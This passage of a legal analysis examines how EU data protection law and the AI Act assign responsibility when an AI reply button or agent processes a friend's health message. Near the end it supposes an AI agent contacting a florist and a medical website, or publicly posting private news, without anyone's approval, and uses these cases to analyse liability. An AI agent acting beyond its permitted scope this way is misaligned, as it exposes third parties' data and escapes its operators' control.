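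The member states at first opposed the new article but later changed their minds. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that their compromise text of 15 April rejected it. The text of 21 May still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, restored it as Article 88bis. ETUCE, the teachers' union federation, complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's safeguards, including those on children and the right to object.

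The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The position is not yet law. Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and the two will then negotiate with the Commission.

Commentators disagree about what the Council's text achieves by mentioning the right to object. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as applying the right to all AI processing, whatever the legal ground. Ana could then object even if her platform relied on contract. noyb thinks it only restates what Article 21 already provides. noyb's reading seems more natural, because a reference to Article 21 includes that article's limits, one of which is that it covers only two grounds. A lawmaker who wanted to remove that limit would be expected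 to say so. On either reading, the companies could still refuse an objection on compelling grounds, which the Commission's version would have ruled out.

Two other parts of the Council's text affect Ben. As Cornelißen describes it, sensitive data may appear in AI training data only as a residue that the company did not set out to collect. The company must delete any it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. This exception would suit a developer who found a few medical details in a huge collection of web pages. It would not suit a reply button well, because Ben's news is the reason Ana wants a draft.

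A new Article 25a would deal with pseudonymised data, which have had names and other direct identifiers removed. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned, but anyone who processes them on a controller's behalf would remain under the GDPR. Whether Ben has a right against the supplier could then depend on its role. A processor would still have to help with his objection. A supplier that receives a thread without names and uses it for its own purposes might argue that the data are not personal for it, so he has no right to object. His best reply would be that his home town and the date of his treatment could still identify him.

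### Apple's requirement to ask first

Apple's App Review Guidelines go further than the GDPR in one respect. As revised in November 2025, they require App Store apps to clearly disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to obtain explicit permission first.

Apple's rule applies whether the platform relies on consent, contract or legitimate interests. The supplier's status also seems to matter little. The GDPR lets a platform send data to its processor without separate permission, but in ordinary language an outside AI company is a third party even if its contract labels it a processor. Ana would therefore see a permission request before her first draft, when refusing can still prevent all the processing that follows.

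Ana's permission would not necessarily be valid consent under the GDPR, which requires consent to be specific, informed and freely given. A platform that asked for permission because Apple required it, but cited legitimate interests as its legal basis in its privacy notice, would be open to the same criticism that noyb made of Bumble. If Ana refused and the platform sent the thread anyway, her refusal would be good evidence against the platform, even though Apple's guidelines are not law.

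The rule also depends on Apple's enforcement. Apple can reject an app that shows no request, but once the thread is on the platform's servers, Apple has little means of checking where the text goes next. Apple has no duty to answer Ana if something goes wrong, and its guidelines do not give her a right to have the supplier's copy deleted. The app asks the person holding the phone, so when Ana taps "Allow", she is also deciding for Ben.

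## How the AI Act's roles meet the data protection roles

Ana's app also has to comply with the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act assigns roles to the companies behind her button based on who sells or uses an AI system, while the GDPR assigns roles based on who decides about personal data. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the Act as a product safety law with some regard for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects a fundamental right directly.

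The AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not mention personal data. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

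### Who is who behind the button

The AI supplier is the provider of a general-purpose model, which other companies can build into their own products. The platform is the provider of an AI system, because it added the instruction, the selection of messages and the button, and offers the result under its own name. The Act's preamble supports this reading, since it describes a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

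The platform may also be a deployer, since it runs the feature on its own servers and can turn it off. The argument that it only supplies a product, and that Ana is the one using it, fits a program she installs on her own computer better than an online service the platform operates for her. Being a deployer would add few duties for now, because most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, and a reply button is not normally one.

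Ana is neither a provider nor a deployer when she writes to a friend. If she and Ben are colleagues using their employer's chat tool, the employer is the deployer and the chat company is the provider.

The AI Act's exclusion for personal use does not quite match the GDPR's household exemption. If Ana posted Ben's news on a public profile with a comment the model had drafted, she could fall outside the household exemption, as Bodil Lindqvist did, and become a controller. She would still not be a deployer under the AI Act, because posting about a friend is not a professional activity.

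### Any AI Act role can go with any GDPR role

The ICO has pointed out that developer and deployer do not correspond to controller and processor. The table gives an example of each combination.

| AI Act role | As controller | As joint controller | As processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model | A supplier that trains its model on consumers' chats | A supplier that gives a start-up free access in return for data to train on, for the transmission of those data | A supplier that only writes drafts for a paying platform |
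| Provider of a system | Ana's messaging platform, for the reply button | A platform whose feature relies on a supplier's agent to choose which messages to fetch | An office software company that runs the button on an employer's instructions |
| Deployer | Ana's employer, once it turns the button on | Two clinics that set up one reply tool for patients they share | A call centre that uses an AI tool to answer a client's customers as the client directs |

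A company can also have a role under one law and none under the other. If the platform downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own servers, the developer is still the model's provider under the AI Act, but it has no data protection role because it never receives Ben's message. The network company that decrypts requests for an AI supplier handles his words as a sub-processor under data protection law, but it has no role under the AI Act because it neither makes the AI nor uses it.

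The AI Act assigns roles for a whole system or model, while the GDPR assigns them for each operation on the data. The supplier is the model's provider throughout, but it may be a processor for the draft and a controller for the safety log. The classifier that checks Ben's message is arguably an AI system too. If the supplier built it for its own use, the supplier may be both its provider and its deployer.

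The Act's term "intended purpose" could be confused with "purpose" in the GDPR. The Act's term means the use the provider intends for a system, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. In the GDPR, the purpose is the reason for processing particular people's data. For Ana's platform the two are the same, because it built the feature to draft replies and sends Ben's message for that reason. Its advertising for the button would therefore be good evidence that it is the controller. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, which fits the supplier's argument that its customers decide what the data are for.

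Contracts can also change more under the AI Act than under the GDPR. A company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, but Article 25 lets a contract allocate the obligations differently. Under the GDPR, joint controllers can divide their duties, but a contract cannot change who is a controller.

### What the AI Act leaves to the GDPR

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process in connection with the Act. The Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two articles. A platform that meets all of a provider's duties under the Act can therefore still break the GDPR, and being a provider does not give it a legal ground for sending Ben's message to anyone.

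One of the two exceptions, Article 59, concerns supervised testing programmes called regulatory sandboxes. The other, Article 4a, lets providers and deployers use special category data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, control access strictly and delete the data afterwards. No other party may receive the data. A platform could hardly rely on this article to send Ben's news to an outside supplier, even for a test, because drafting a reply is not bias detection.

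A supplier might instead cite the AI Act to justify its safety log. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a supplier could argue that it needs logs to do so. But it would then be keeping the log to meet its own legal duty, which would make it the log's controller. Ben would then have no right to object under Article 21 either.

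The argument is weak for ordinary drafts, because a general duty to reduce risks does not oblige a supplier to keep everyone's text for 30 days. The preamble to the amending law lists abuse detection among possible safeguards against AI-made intimate images, but it also says that companies that follow up misuse should comply fully with data protection law.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

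Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The platform could comply by labelling Ana's button. Ben gets no notice, because he only receives a message that Ana decided to send. If the app had an assistant that answered Ben by itself, he would be dealing with AI directly and the provider would have to make sure he knew.

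Providers must also mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. Article 50 exempts tools that help with standard editing, which would cover a spelling correction but probably not a whole reply. The mark would do little for Ben, because it need not appear on his screen and may not survive if Ana rewrites the draft. A separate duty to disclose AI-written text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

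The GDPR requires the controller to tell Ana and, unless an exception applies, Ben which company received the thread, why, and how long it will keep it. Telling Ana that a machine wrote the draft does not give her this information. In *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026), Stephan Geering of the education software company Blackboard contrasts the aims of the two laws, saying that transparency under the GDPR allows people to exercise their rights, while transparency about AI can help build trust in the technology.

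The two notices can also come from different companies. In the office example, the chat company has to build the AI notice into its product, while the employer has to explain what happens to the messages.

### High-risk uses

The heaviest duties in the AI Act concern high-risk uses. The examples on the European Commission's web page *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides whether someone gets a loan, but not software that suggests a reply to a friend.

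Article 25 covers anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Suppose Ana's employer starts using the AI in its chat tool to rank job applicants based on their messages. Because the employer changed the system's purpose, it replaces the chat company as the system's provider. The employer was already the controller under the GDPR and remains so.

The chat company must then help the employer by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. It does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Most software companies will probably do this, since it takes one sentence in the terms of service.

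A company that sells a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the model's supplier that specifies the information, technical access and help the seller needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty or the duty to help a new provider. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Ana's platform cannot use these rules to get more information about a reply button.

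Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must, where applicable, use the provider's instructions when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a controller's duty under the GDPR. Lawmakers evidently expected many deployers to be controllers. The words "where applicable" allow for deployers that are not controllers, such as the call centre in the table.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies, to assess the effects of a high-risk system on fundamental rights. Since the amendments, they can copy or refer to the relevant parts of their data protection assessment instead of writing them again.

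Article 26 also requires deployers to keep, for at least six months, the logs that a high-risk system generates and that are under their control. Data protection law can require a different period. An employer that ranks applicants with its chat tool therefore can't rely on the six-month rule alone to refuse an applicant's request to delete a message about her health.

### Whether the platform learns enough to be a controller

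The ICO's case for joint control rests partly on how little customers know about a closed model. Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers to disclose some of the missing information. A supplier must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do, and this must include the type and origin of the training data. The supplier must also publish a summary of the training content. It can still protect its trade secrets, so the platform will not see the data themselves.

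This information helps the platform judge whether the model might invent a diagnosis for Ben. It does not cover who keeps his message, for how long, or which subcontractors can access it. The platform has to get those facts through the contract that Article 28 of the GDPR requires. The facts missing in the European Commission's dispute with the EDPS were of this kind, and model documentation would not have supplied them.

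A platform that reads both sets of documents probably knows enough to be a real controller for the drafts. Reading them does less to make it a controller for a fixed safety log, because the supplier made that decision and the platform only learned of it. A platform also cannot avoid being a controller by knowing less, as the Austrian case about Microsoft's school software illustrates.

Ana's employer is in a weaker position than the platform. Article 53 of the AI Act benefits companies that build AI systems, and the Act requires instructions for deployers only if the system is high-risk. The employer is the controller in the office example, but the Act gives it no right to most of what the platform has learned from the supplier. It has to ask the platform, which as its processor must provide the information needed to show compliance with Article 28 of the GDPR. *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI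 Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* (Andrews, 2025) reports that Anahita Valakche of Microsoft urged regulators to clarify what an upstream provider owes a deployer.

### The dates now in force

The amending law postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives August 2028 as the date of full application.

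| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on Ana's button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and duties on staff knowledge of AI | The platform must help its staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | The supplier must document its model for the platform |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50; enforcement against model providers | The platform must make clear that Ana is dealing with AI |
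| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material; marking of AI content by systems already on the market before 2 August | The platform must mark drafts, unless they count as standard editing |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | None, unless someone puts the tool to such a use |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | None |

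Articles 25 to 27 belong to the high-risk rules, so they apply only from the last two dates. Even then, most high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. An employer that buys a CV-sorting tool in 2027 may therefore use it for years without having to meet the duties in Article 26, although the GDPR applies from the first day.

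### The joint guidelines

The European Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In November 2025, Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, expected them early in 2026, according to Andrews. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS promised them for "later this year". In March, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a draft would appear within months. In June, according to Roccia, a final version still seemed possible by the end of the year.

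As of early December, the Commission and the Board do not appear to have published even a draft of the guidelines. They consulted the public on their earlier joint guidelines about the Digital Markets Act before preparing the final text, according to *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from AZOP, Croatia's data protection authority. If they do the same here, the final guidelines will almost certainly not appear in 2026.

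Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, outlined the guidelines at a conference in Dublin. They are to cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may allow companies to combine the fundamental rights assessment and the data protection assessment in one document. Pažereckaitė added that a company that needs a fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a data protection assessment too, but not necessarily the other way round.

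Who counts as a controller is not on that list, though it could come up under accountability. The Board seems unlikely to announce a general rule. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July draft about collecting online data to train models, recommend working out the roles case by case. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 of the AI Act. Those guidelines may answer Valakche's question about what suppliers owe their customers, but only for high-risk systems.

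### Who enforces which law

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, so Ana's AI supplier answers to it for the model. With some exceptions, the amended Article 75 also makes the AI Office responsible for AI systems when the same company or group made both the system and the model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems, as well as deployers outside the provider's group, such as Ana's employer.

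An independent messaging app that buys its model from a supplier would therefore normally answer to a national authority for the button. If the supplier bought the app, the AI Office would supervise it instead. The AI Office supervises Snapchat's My AI, even though OpenAI supplies the technology, because the Commission has designated Snapchat as a very large platform. Size alone might not qualify a messaging service for that designation, because the Digital Services Act excludes private messaging.

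Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR in all these cases, whoever made the model. According to its *FAQs*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission also has functions under the AI Act, but Ireland has yet to pass the legislation on the regulator's supervision and enforcement powers. The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions under the AI Act and under the data protection regulation that applies to them instead of the GDPR.

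Under the amended Article 77, a data protection authority can ask a market surveillance authority for documents it needs for its own work, and the market surveillance authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These documents could show who chose how much of Ana's thread to send. But under Article 75a, the AI Office may use the information it collects with its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it is unclear whether it could pass that information to a data protection authority investigating the same supplier.

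Ben could complain under either the AI Act or the GDPR. If an assistant answered him without revealing that it was a machine, a market surveillance authority could fine the provider, but he would have to use the GDPR to get his message deleted.

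## Where nobody answers for processing at the moment of use

Suppose the model misreads the news from Ben, who has never seen a notice about the button. He wrote that his test results were back and that he starts treatment on Monday. He did not mention that the treatment is for an overactive thyroid, and the draft on Ana's screen begins "I'm so sorry to hear about the cancer".

The GDPR lets him ask for four things: information about the use of his message, a lawful ground for using his health data, access to the data, and correction of the false statement. For each of the four allocations, the table shows which party owes each duty and whether that party can perform it. The last column covers only the copies that the supplier keeps for its own purposes.

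| Duty towards Ben | Ana is the controller | Platform is the controller, supplier its processor | Platform and supplier are joint controllers | Supplier is a separate controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him | Nobody owes it | The platform, which can reach him in the app | Both, through the platform | The supplier, which has no contact with him |
| Have a ground for his health data | Nobody owes it | The platform, which has not asked for his consent | Each company, and neither has asked | The supplier, which has no way to ask |
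| Give him access | Nobody owes it | The platform, for whatever still exists | Either, but the supplier needs the platform's help to find his words | The supplier, which may not know which entries concern him |
| Correct the false draft | Nobody owes it | The platform, while a copy exists | Either, while a copy exists | The supplier, while its log lasts |

Ana owes nothing because of the household exemption. If she and Ben are colleagues, their employer takes the platform's place.

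### Telling Ben, and people who never joined the app

The platform collected the message from Ben when he typed it into the app, so Article 13 of the GDPR applies and he should have had the required information by then. If the company added the button later, it had to inform him before using his messages for the new purpose. But the notice may list "categories of recipients" instead of names, so a line about "providers of AI services" in a long privacy policy might be enough on that point. If Ben requests access, he is entitled to learn who the actual recipients are, unless the company cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Court of Justice held this in January 2023, in a case about Austria's postal company.

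Ben's message might also mention that his brother Tom, who has never installed the app, is driving him to the clinic. Article 14 covers Tom because the platform got his data from someone else, and it normally requires the company to tell him within a month. If telling him is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the company can publish the information instead. The platform has only Tom's first name, so a page on its website is probably enough. A supplier that is the controller of its own log can make the same argument about Ben. The law therefore lets companies process data about people they can't reach if they publish a notice, even though those people have no reason to read it.

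The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the EU member states want to simplify the duty to inform in some "low risk" situations. Ana's platform could hardly benefit, because a June draft of the states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), does not give the exemption to controllers that pass data to other recipients or process special category data.

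### Health data that are false

No company in the table that needs a legal ground for processing Ben's health data has one. This is a breach of the law rather than a gap in it, because Article 9 forbids the processing unless an exception applies, and in three of the four columns somebody is responsible for the processing.

The mistake in the draft does not help the companies, because the Court of Justice held in its 2023 judgment about Meta that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The ban therefore covers the draft's incorrect reference to Ben having cancer as well as information about his actual thyroid condition.

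The planned exception for residual sensitive data in AI would not help either. According to the preamble to the Council of the EU's June draft, the exception should not cover sensitive data that someone provides to an AI system in use, as the platform does when it sends Ben's thread to the model.

### Finding and correcting the draft

If Ana deletes the draft and neither company keeps it, there is no copy to give Ben, but he can still ask what happened to his message. In June 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can obtain the dates on which an organisation consulted their data and the purposes for which it did so. A platform that records when it sends messages to its supplier may therefore have to give Ben the dates. If he and Ana were the only people in the conversation, he would then know that she had used the button.

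Any surviving copy of the draft is also about Ana, who never chose to send it. Article 15 protects other people's rights when a company hands over copies, so the platform might reasonably give Ben the words about his illness and withhold the rest.

Correction is harder. Article 16 gives Ben a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but if Ana discards the draft, there is nothing left to correct, even though she may now believe he has cancer. If she sends it, Ben will read it and can correct her himself. His right matters more if the app's assistant has saved "Ben has cancer" in a memory it uses for later drafts. The platform can correct that record in seconds, but Ben can't ask it to unless he knows the record exists.

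A false statement can also come from the model itself. In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block information about him more broadly. The problem is milder with a reply button, because the error about Ben came from misreading a thread, not from anything the model had learned about him. The platform can instruct the model never to name an illness that the thread does not mention.

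That instruction is probably part of the platform's legal duty. Article 5 requires a controller to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, with no exception for text that exists for ten seconds. If nobody stores the output, the controller has to meet this duty before the draft appears, because a correction under Article 16 would come too late.

### When the supplier says it has no personal data

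The platform could remove the names before sending the thread. The supplier might then say that it has never held personal data about Ben, and so owes him no duties under any of the four allocations.

The leading case on this argument arose from the 2017 resolution of Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and passed some of them, without names, to the advisory company Deloitte. Several people complained to the EDPS that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023. The Court of Justice of the EU set the General Court's ruling aside on 4 September 2025 and sent the case back, according to its press release *Judgment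 of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

The Court held that pseudonymised data are personal data in some cases but not in others. They are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone once the names are removed. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that Deloitte had to be unable to reverse the pseudonymisation or to identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information.

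The Court judged the duty to inform from the controller's perspective instead, because that duty belongs to the relationship between the controller and the person. It depends on whether the controller could identify the person when it collected the data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports the same conclusion and the Court's finding that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them from the comments. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

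Under the ruling, the platform behind Ana's button must tell Ben that his messages go to an AI supplier, because the platform knows who he is even if the supplier doesn't. The supplier can still argue in principle that it cannot identify Ben, but this will rarely succeed with a private conversation, because the details that remain can identify him. The supplier might point to a contract that bans it from trying. The Court's case law treats identification as unlikely where the law prohibits it, but a clause between two companies is weaker than a statutory ban, and the EDPS gave little credit to Microsoft's self-imposed ban.

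The supplier's argument works best for short, dull requests, such as one asking for a polite way to say no to lunch.

### The proposed definition

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would add a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. It would also specify that information does not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

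That addition matters when data travel through several companies. Suppose the supplier sends the nameless thread to a search company, which can match the clinic and the date with Ben's own searches. Under the Commission's wording, the thread would be personal data only for the search company. But under the Council of the EU's June draft, if the supplier cannot rule out that the next company can identify Ben, both passing on the thread and what the next company does with it count as processing personal data.

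Businesses wanted the Commission's version. In March 2026 the D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland, called the member states' plan to drop it "not a good idea". Regulators opposed the Commission's version, and the member states sided with them. According to White, Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

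They want the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation is good enough, which a Council of the EU working paper presents as the follow-up to *EDPS v SRB*. Under the June draft, the Board's chair would have to request the opinion within six months of the law entering into force, so suppliers and platforms will have to apply the Court's test on their own for some time.

### When the platform does not know enough

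Staff at the platform may want to put things right for Ben but be unable to, because they cannot see why the model wrote "cancer". The supplier knows more about the model but does not know what is wrong with Ben. The ICO saw this weakness in contracts that make the customer the sole controller.

A platform that does not know how its supplier's model behaves still has a controller's duties. It has to be able to prove that it complies with the GDPR, so a platform that knows nothing about the model is more likely to be in breach than one that knows a little. The platform can also find out much of what it does not know. It could write a thousand invented threads about test results, send them to the model and count how often the draft names an illness that nobody mentioned. This would show whether the feature is fit to launch, and it requires no access to the training data.

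The platform can't find out by testing what the supplier does after sending back the draft. The supplier might have kept a sample of real threads to evaluate a new model, and the drafts would look the same either way. The platform therefore depends on audit reports and the supplier's word. A dating app with ten employees can ask for more information, as the ICO advises, but it cannot make the supplier answer.

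### When an agent picks the recipients

An AI agent makes the problem worse because it decides some of the steps itself. Suppose Ana tells an assistant to "do something nice for Ben". It reads their messages, looks up his clinic, searches a medical website for his likely diagnosis and orders flowers to his home. The florist now has his address, and the website may have received a query about his health. Neither Ana nor any employee of the platform or the AI supplier chose the florist or the website.

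Only a controller may decide who receives the data, because that is one of the essential means of processing. Software cannot be the controller, because the GDPR's definition covers only people and organisations. The better view is that whoever let the agent choose recipients made the decision in general terms. A company that lets an agent contact any website has decided that any website may be a recipient. On that view, the platform is responsible if it built the agent into its app and set its limits, and the supplier is responsible if Ana signed up with it directly. The platform and supplier may still be joint controllers if the supplier's design steers the agent.

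A weakness of this argument is that the more freedom a company gives its agent, the less the company knows about what it has decided. The company cannot tell Ben who received his data unless the agent keeps a record, and it cannot check a recipient's safeguards before the agent finds the recipient. The ICO's list of activities in the AI supply chain includes queries sent to other companies through plug-ins, such as one for a travel booking website, so a regulator would probably examine each query separately.

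When Ana connects an agent to her own inbox, the messaging platform may not be responsible for what the agent does there. The platform delivered Ben's message to Ana, as it was supposed to, and her agent then read it. The household exemption probably covers Ana, so the agent's supplier is the only company left to tell Ben how his data is being used. The supplier can do this easily if the agent writes to Ben. Article 14 requires a controller that uses someone's data to communicate with them to inform them in its first message at the latest, and the notice could be one line at the bottom of that message.

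### The Irish statement on agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission published a statement on AI agents on 4 December 2026, after several weeks of talks with global technology companies that it supervises for the EU. The statement described an agent's access to private messages as "on an unprecedented scale". The regulator did not name the companies that had committed not to train on private messages, but it will check that they keep that commitment and may take further action if they do not.

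The regulator was more cautious about special category data. It saw significant risks in connecting agents to apps that hold health data. Companies may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have committed not to train on it, but talks on this continue.

The statement helps Ben with only one of his problems, because the regulator limited it to the use of personal data for training. The regulator did not decide whether an agent may read his message, who must tell him, or whether the agent may send his address to a florist. It and its counterparts in other countries are still assessing the other data protection issues that agents raise. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reported in September that the Irish regulator expects to deal with more agents and says its talks with companies have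 significantly improved compliance.

Talks can move faster than an inquiry, and these ended with commitments before the training began. But they produced no published decision about who controls what an agent does, so a company that did not take part has little guidance.

### Compensation for Ben

If the false draft harms Ben, he can claim compensation under Article 82 without settling every question about roles. Suppose Ana believes the draft and tells two mutual friends, and Ben spends a week explaining that he isn't dying. He has to show that a breach of the GDPR caused him damage. The damage can be emotional, and the Court of Justice held in May 2023 that it need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. On the day it decided *EDPS v SRB*, the Court also ruled on a German bank that had sent a job applicant's private message about pay to someone who knew him. It held that negative feelings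 such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves them and shows that the breach caused them.

The platform would probably blame the model or Ana. Blaming the model should fail. In April 2024 the Court held that a company cannot escape liability merely by blaming an employee who ignored its instructions, and it would be strange if a company could do so by blaming software it had chosen. Blaming Ana is more promising, because she could see that Ben's real message did not mention cancer, and a court might find that she caused the rumour. Ben may therefore have a stronger and simpler claim that the platform had no lawful ground for sending news of his treatment to another company.

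A supplier that is only a processor is harder to hold liable, because it does not obviously breach a processor's duties when its model makes a mistake while following instructions.

Even if Ben won, the claim may not be worth the effort. In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for people who had merely lost control of their Facebook data, which is less than most lawyers charge for an hour. Ben would also need evidence, and he would naturally seek it through an access request. The Council of the EU's June draft would let companies refuse requests made with an abusive intention, and its preamble mentions requests made solely to obtain compensation. Ben has other reasons for asking, but he might have to argue about them first.

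### Fining the platform for what its supplier did

Regulators can fine a controller for its processor's work, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023 in *NVSC*, a case about Lithuania's National Public Health Centre. In 2020 the centre asked a company to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. The public could download the app for several weeks, but the centre never bought it. The regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the developer €3,000. The centre argued that it was not a controller.

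The Court held that the centre could be a controller even though it had not processed any data itself, expressly agreed to particular operations or acquired the app. It would have avoided being a controller only if it had expressly objected before the app became public. A platform that launches a reply button has gone much further than the centre did.

However, the Court held that a controller is not responsible for a processor that processed the data for its own purposes, in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements, or in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed. If a supplier secretly trains on Ben's message, the platform can rely on these exceptions, and the supplier becomes the controller under Article 28(10) of the GDPR and is responsible instead.

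An agent could produce a case where it is less clear who the controller is. If the platform's agent posts Ben's news on a public page, which neither company wanted, the platform can say that nobody could think it had agreed to that. The supplier can reply that Article 28(10) applies only if it determined a purpose, and that it determined none because its model went wrong. Together, the two rules might leave the posting itself without a controller.

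Both companies have their own security duties under Article 32, which narrows the gap. An agent that can publish private messages without anyone's approval is a security failure, and a regulator can fine the company that allowed it. Under *NVSC* a fine also requires intention or negligence, but a company can be negligent without knowing that it was breaking the law. By now no platform could plausibly claim that it did not expect a language model to make mistakes.

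The public posting would also be a personal data breach, which a controller must report to its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Council of the EU's June draft would require reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk and would give controllers 96 hours to make them. Regulators would then hear about fewer of an agent's smaller errors, which might warn them of a larger one.

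### Duties that start with the design

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only the data they need for each purpose. This duty does not depend on what Ben knows. For the button, it could mean sending three messages instead of fifty, and having Ana's phone hold back any message that shows signs of health data. For an agent, it could mean limiting which companies it may contact to a fixed list, recording each contact, and asking Ana before sending anything about another person.

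The article currently binds only controllers, and the preamble merely encourages product makers to take data protection into account. The Council of the EU's June draft would extend the duty to processors, including the rule that data should by default be stored no longer than necessary. A supplier that keeps every thread for 30 days could then have to justify that default itself, even if it only acts on the platform's instructions. The draft leaves the controller solely responsible for deciding the purpose and means. A developer that publishes a model for others to run and never receives anyone's messages would still have no duty towards Ben.

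### Which gaps are in the law

Most of Ben's difficulties come from enforcement. The platform already has to tell him about the supplier, get his explicit consent or rely on another exception for his health data, and take reasonable steps to stop the model inventing illnesses. If it does none of this, the law is clear enough for a regulator to act. But Ben cannot complain about a reply button he doesn't know exists. An organisation such as noyb can complain for him, in some countries without being asked, but it also has to find out about the button first. Regulators can open inquiries on their own initiative, and anyone can find a reply button by installing the app and pressing it.

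The law itself leaves a few gaps. Nobody has to notify Tom personally. A supplier that truly cannot identify anyone in a thread has no obligations to those people when it uses the text for its own purposes. If Ana remembers a false sentence that has been deleted from every server, nobody can correct it. There are reasons for these gaps. A law that required companies to identify and contact everyone mentioned in a private message would force them to collect far more about Tom than his first name.

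Agents are harder to classify. The existing definition of a controller probably covers the company that sets an agent's limits, but no court has confirmed this, and the member states' plans for AI mainly address the legal ground for processing instead. noyb warns that their proposed rule would extend to people who have never been customers of an AI company. The rule would make it easier for a supplier to justify reading Ben's ordinary messages, but would not require its agent to record who else received them.
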